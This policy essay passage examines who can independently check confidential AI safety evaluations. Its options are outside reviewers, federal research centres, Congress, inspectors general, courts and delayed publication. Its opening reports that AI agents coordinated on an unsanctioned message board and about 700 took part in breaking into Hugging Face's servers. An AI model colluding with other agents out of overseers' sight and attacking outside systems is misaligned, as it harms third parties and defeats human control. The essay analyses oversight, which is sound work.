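When the public can't see the evidence, someone independent can read it and report on it. After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI invited two outside evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the evaluators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They published their analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, so readers without access to the transcripts could compare two accounts by people who had read them.

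However, OpenAI invited the reviewers, and the attack had a victim outside the company, which made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent. A developer with a worrying test result that nobody else knows about is under much less pressure to invite anyone. Reviewers may also have to let the company remove passages before publication. They can partly make up for this by stating how much the company removed and why, and whether the removed evidence supports the published conclusion. A reviewer who isn't allowed to disclose even that should probably decline the job.

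The NSA director both helps set the standard for a covered model and applies it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a technical error in classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint qualified federally funded research and development centres to assess these evaluations, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. Such centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

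The centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, and the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. They would be well placed to notice a badly designed test, but this dependence would make it harder for them to complain if officials used a good test unfairly. One of the suggested centres, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, also built the reporting platform that Gold Eagle uses, so it should not assess that programme. Adding an assessor would also take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

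Members of Congress can question officials more freely. They can read classified information without a security clearance, although their staff need one, and they control agencies' budgets. A committee could read the threshold and all 28 messages about trusted partners, then tell the public, without naming anyone, whether the choices looked reasonable. Few members could judge a virology test alone, so they would need cleared technical advisers. They also have to know there is something to ask for, and Budd's letter suggests they may not always be told.

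Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can examine classified programmes and report problems to Congress. The NSA, Commerce and the Treasury each have one. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the national cyber director's office and the science office, does not, so no inspector general has clear authority over the office that answered the records request. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal, and President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. As a useful backstop, Tech Policy Press suggests requiring a reviewing body to notify an inspector general or Congress if it misses a mandatory public report. If it kept missing reports, its authority would expire unless Congress renewed it.

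A judge in the Protect Democracy case could read the withheld records in private. Judges usually defer to officials on national security, but the framework is only seven pages long. Reading it would show whether the government could release part of it, but the judge could not tell whether the tests are any good.

Of these checks, only delayed publication eventually lets everyone see what was shared. If an American official can't set an earlier date for declassification, the default is usually ten years. That may suit a weapon design, but most findings about a particular model will be mainly of historical interest long before then. A period such as the Frontier Model Forum's 12 months fits AI much better. The score and date of a test can be published on that schedule even if details of a biological weapon need to stay secret for longer.

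### Signs of a working channel

An outsider can judge a channel partly by what its operators publish about how it runs. These are the main signs for three American channels in early December 2026:

| Sign | Frontier Model Forum | CAISI | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and membership | Published | Subjects and main partners named | Neither published |
| Number of exchanges or tests | None published | More than 40 evaluations by May | None published |
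| Response time | None published | One public case, fixed within a business day | Up to 30 days for access, with no published results |
| Recorded fixes | General descriptions | The flaws in ChatGPT Agent | None published |
| Date for reviewing secrecy | Suggested for some weaknesses | None published | None published |

CAISI does better than its recent silence suggests, but mostly because of what it and OpenAI published before the halt. The forum could fill most of its gaps by publishing one page a year.

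A single count of exchanges can be misleading, because members could share hundreds of trivial jailbreaks and no findings about dangerous capabilities. With separate totals for each category, outsiders could see the difference and compare the totals with system cards. If three members announce in a year that their models have crossed a danger threshold, but the forum reports no exchanges about capabilities, the members are probably not using the channel for its hardest purpose. UK AISI already publishes trends from its research on more than 30 frontier systems, so this kind of reporting is compatible with sensitive work.

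A report on response times should give both the median time for completed fixes and the number of findings still open after, say, 90 days. Suppose a channel handles 40 findings in a year. Companies fix 30 of them in a median of two days, but the other 10 are still open after six months. The median alone would make the channel look excellent, although a quarter of the problems remain. For capabilities that nobody can fix, the channel could record whether the recipients tested their own models and whether they changed their safeguards.

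A recorded fix is the most persuasive sign that a confidential channel works, because people outside the channel can sometimes confirm it. The record should include roughly what was wrong, who found it, how long the repair took and whether anyone tested the model again. The public account of CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent includes most of these details without giving attackers a usable method.

The easiest sign to provide is a date for reviewing the secrecy. The White House could announce that on July 31, 2027, a year after the date on the document, it will review the framework and publish every paragraph that no longer needs protection. Officials who wanted to keep a paragraph secret would have to give a written reason to an inspector general or a congressional committee.
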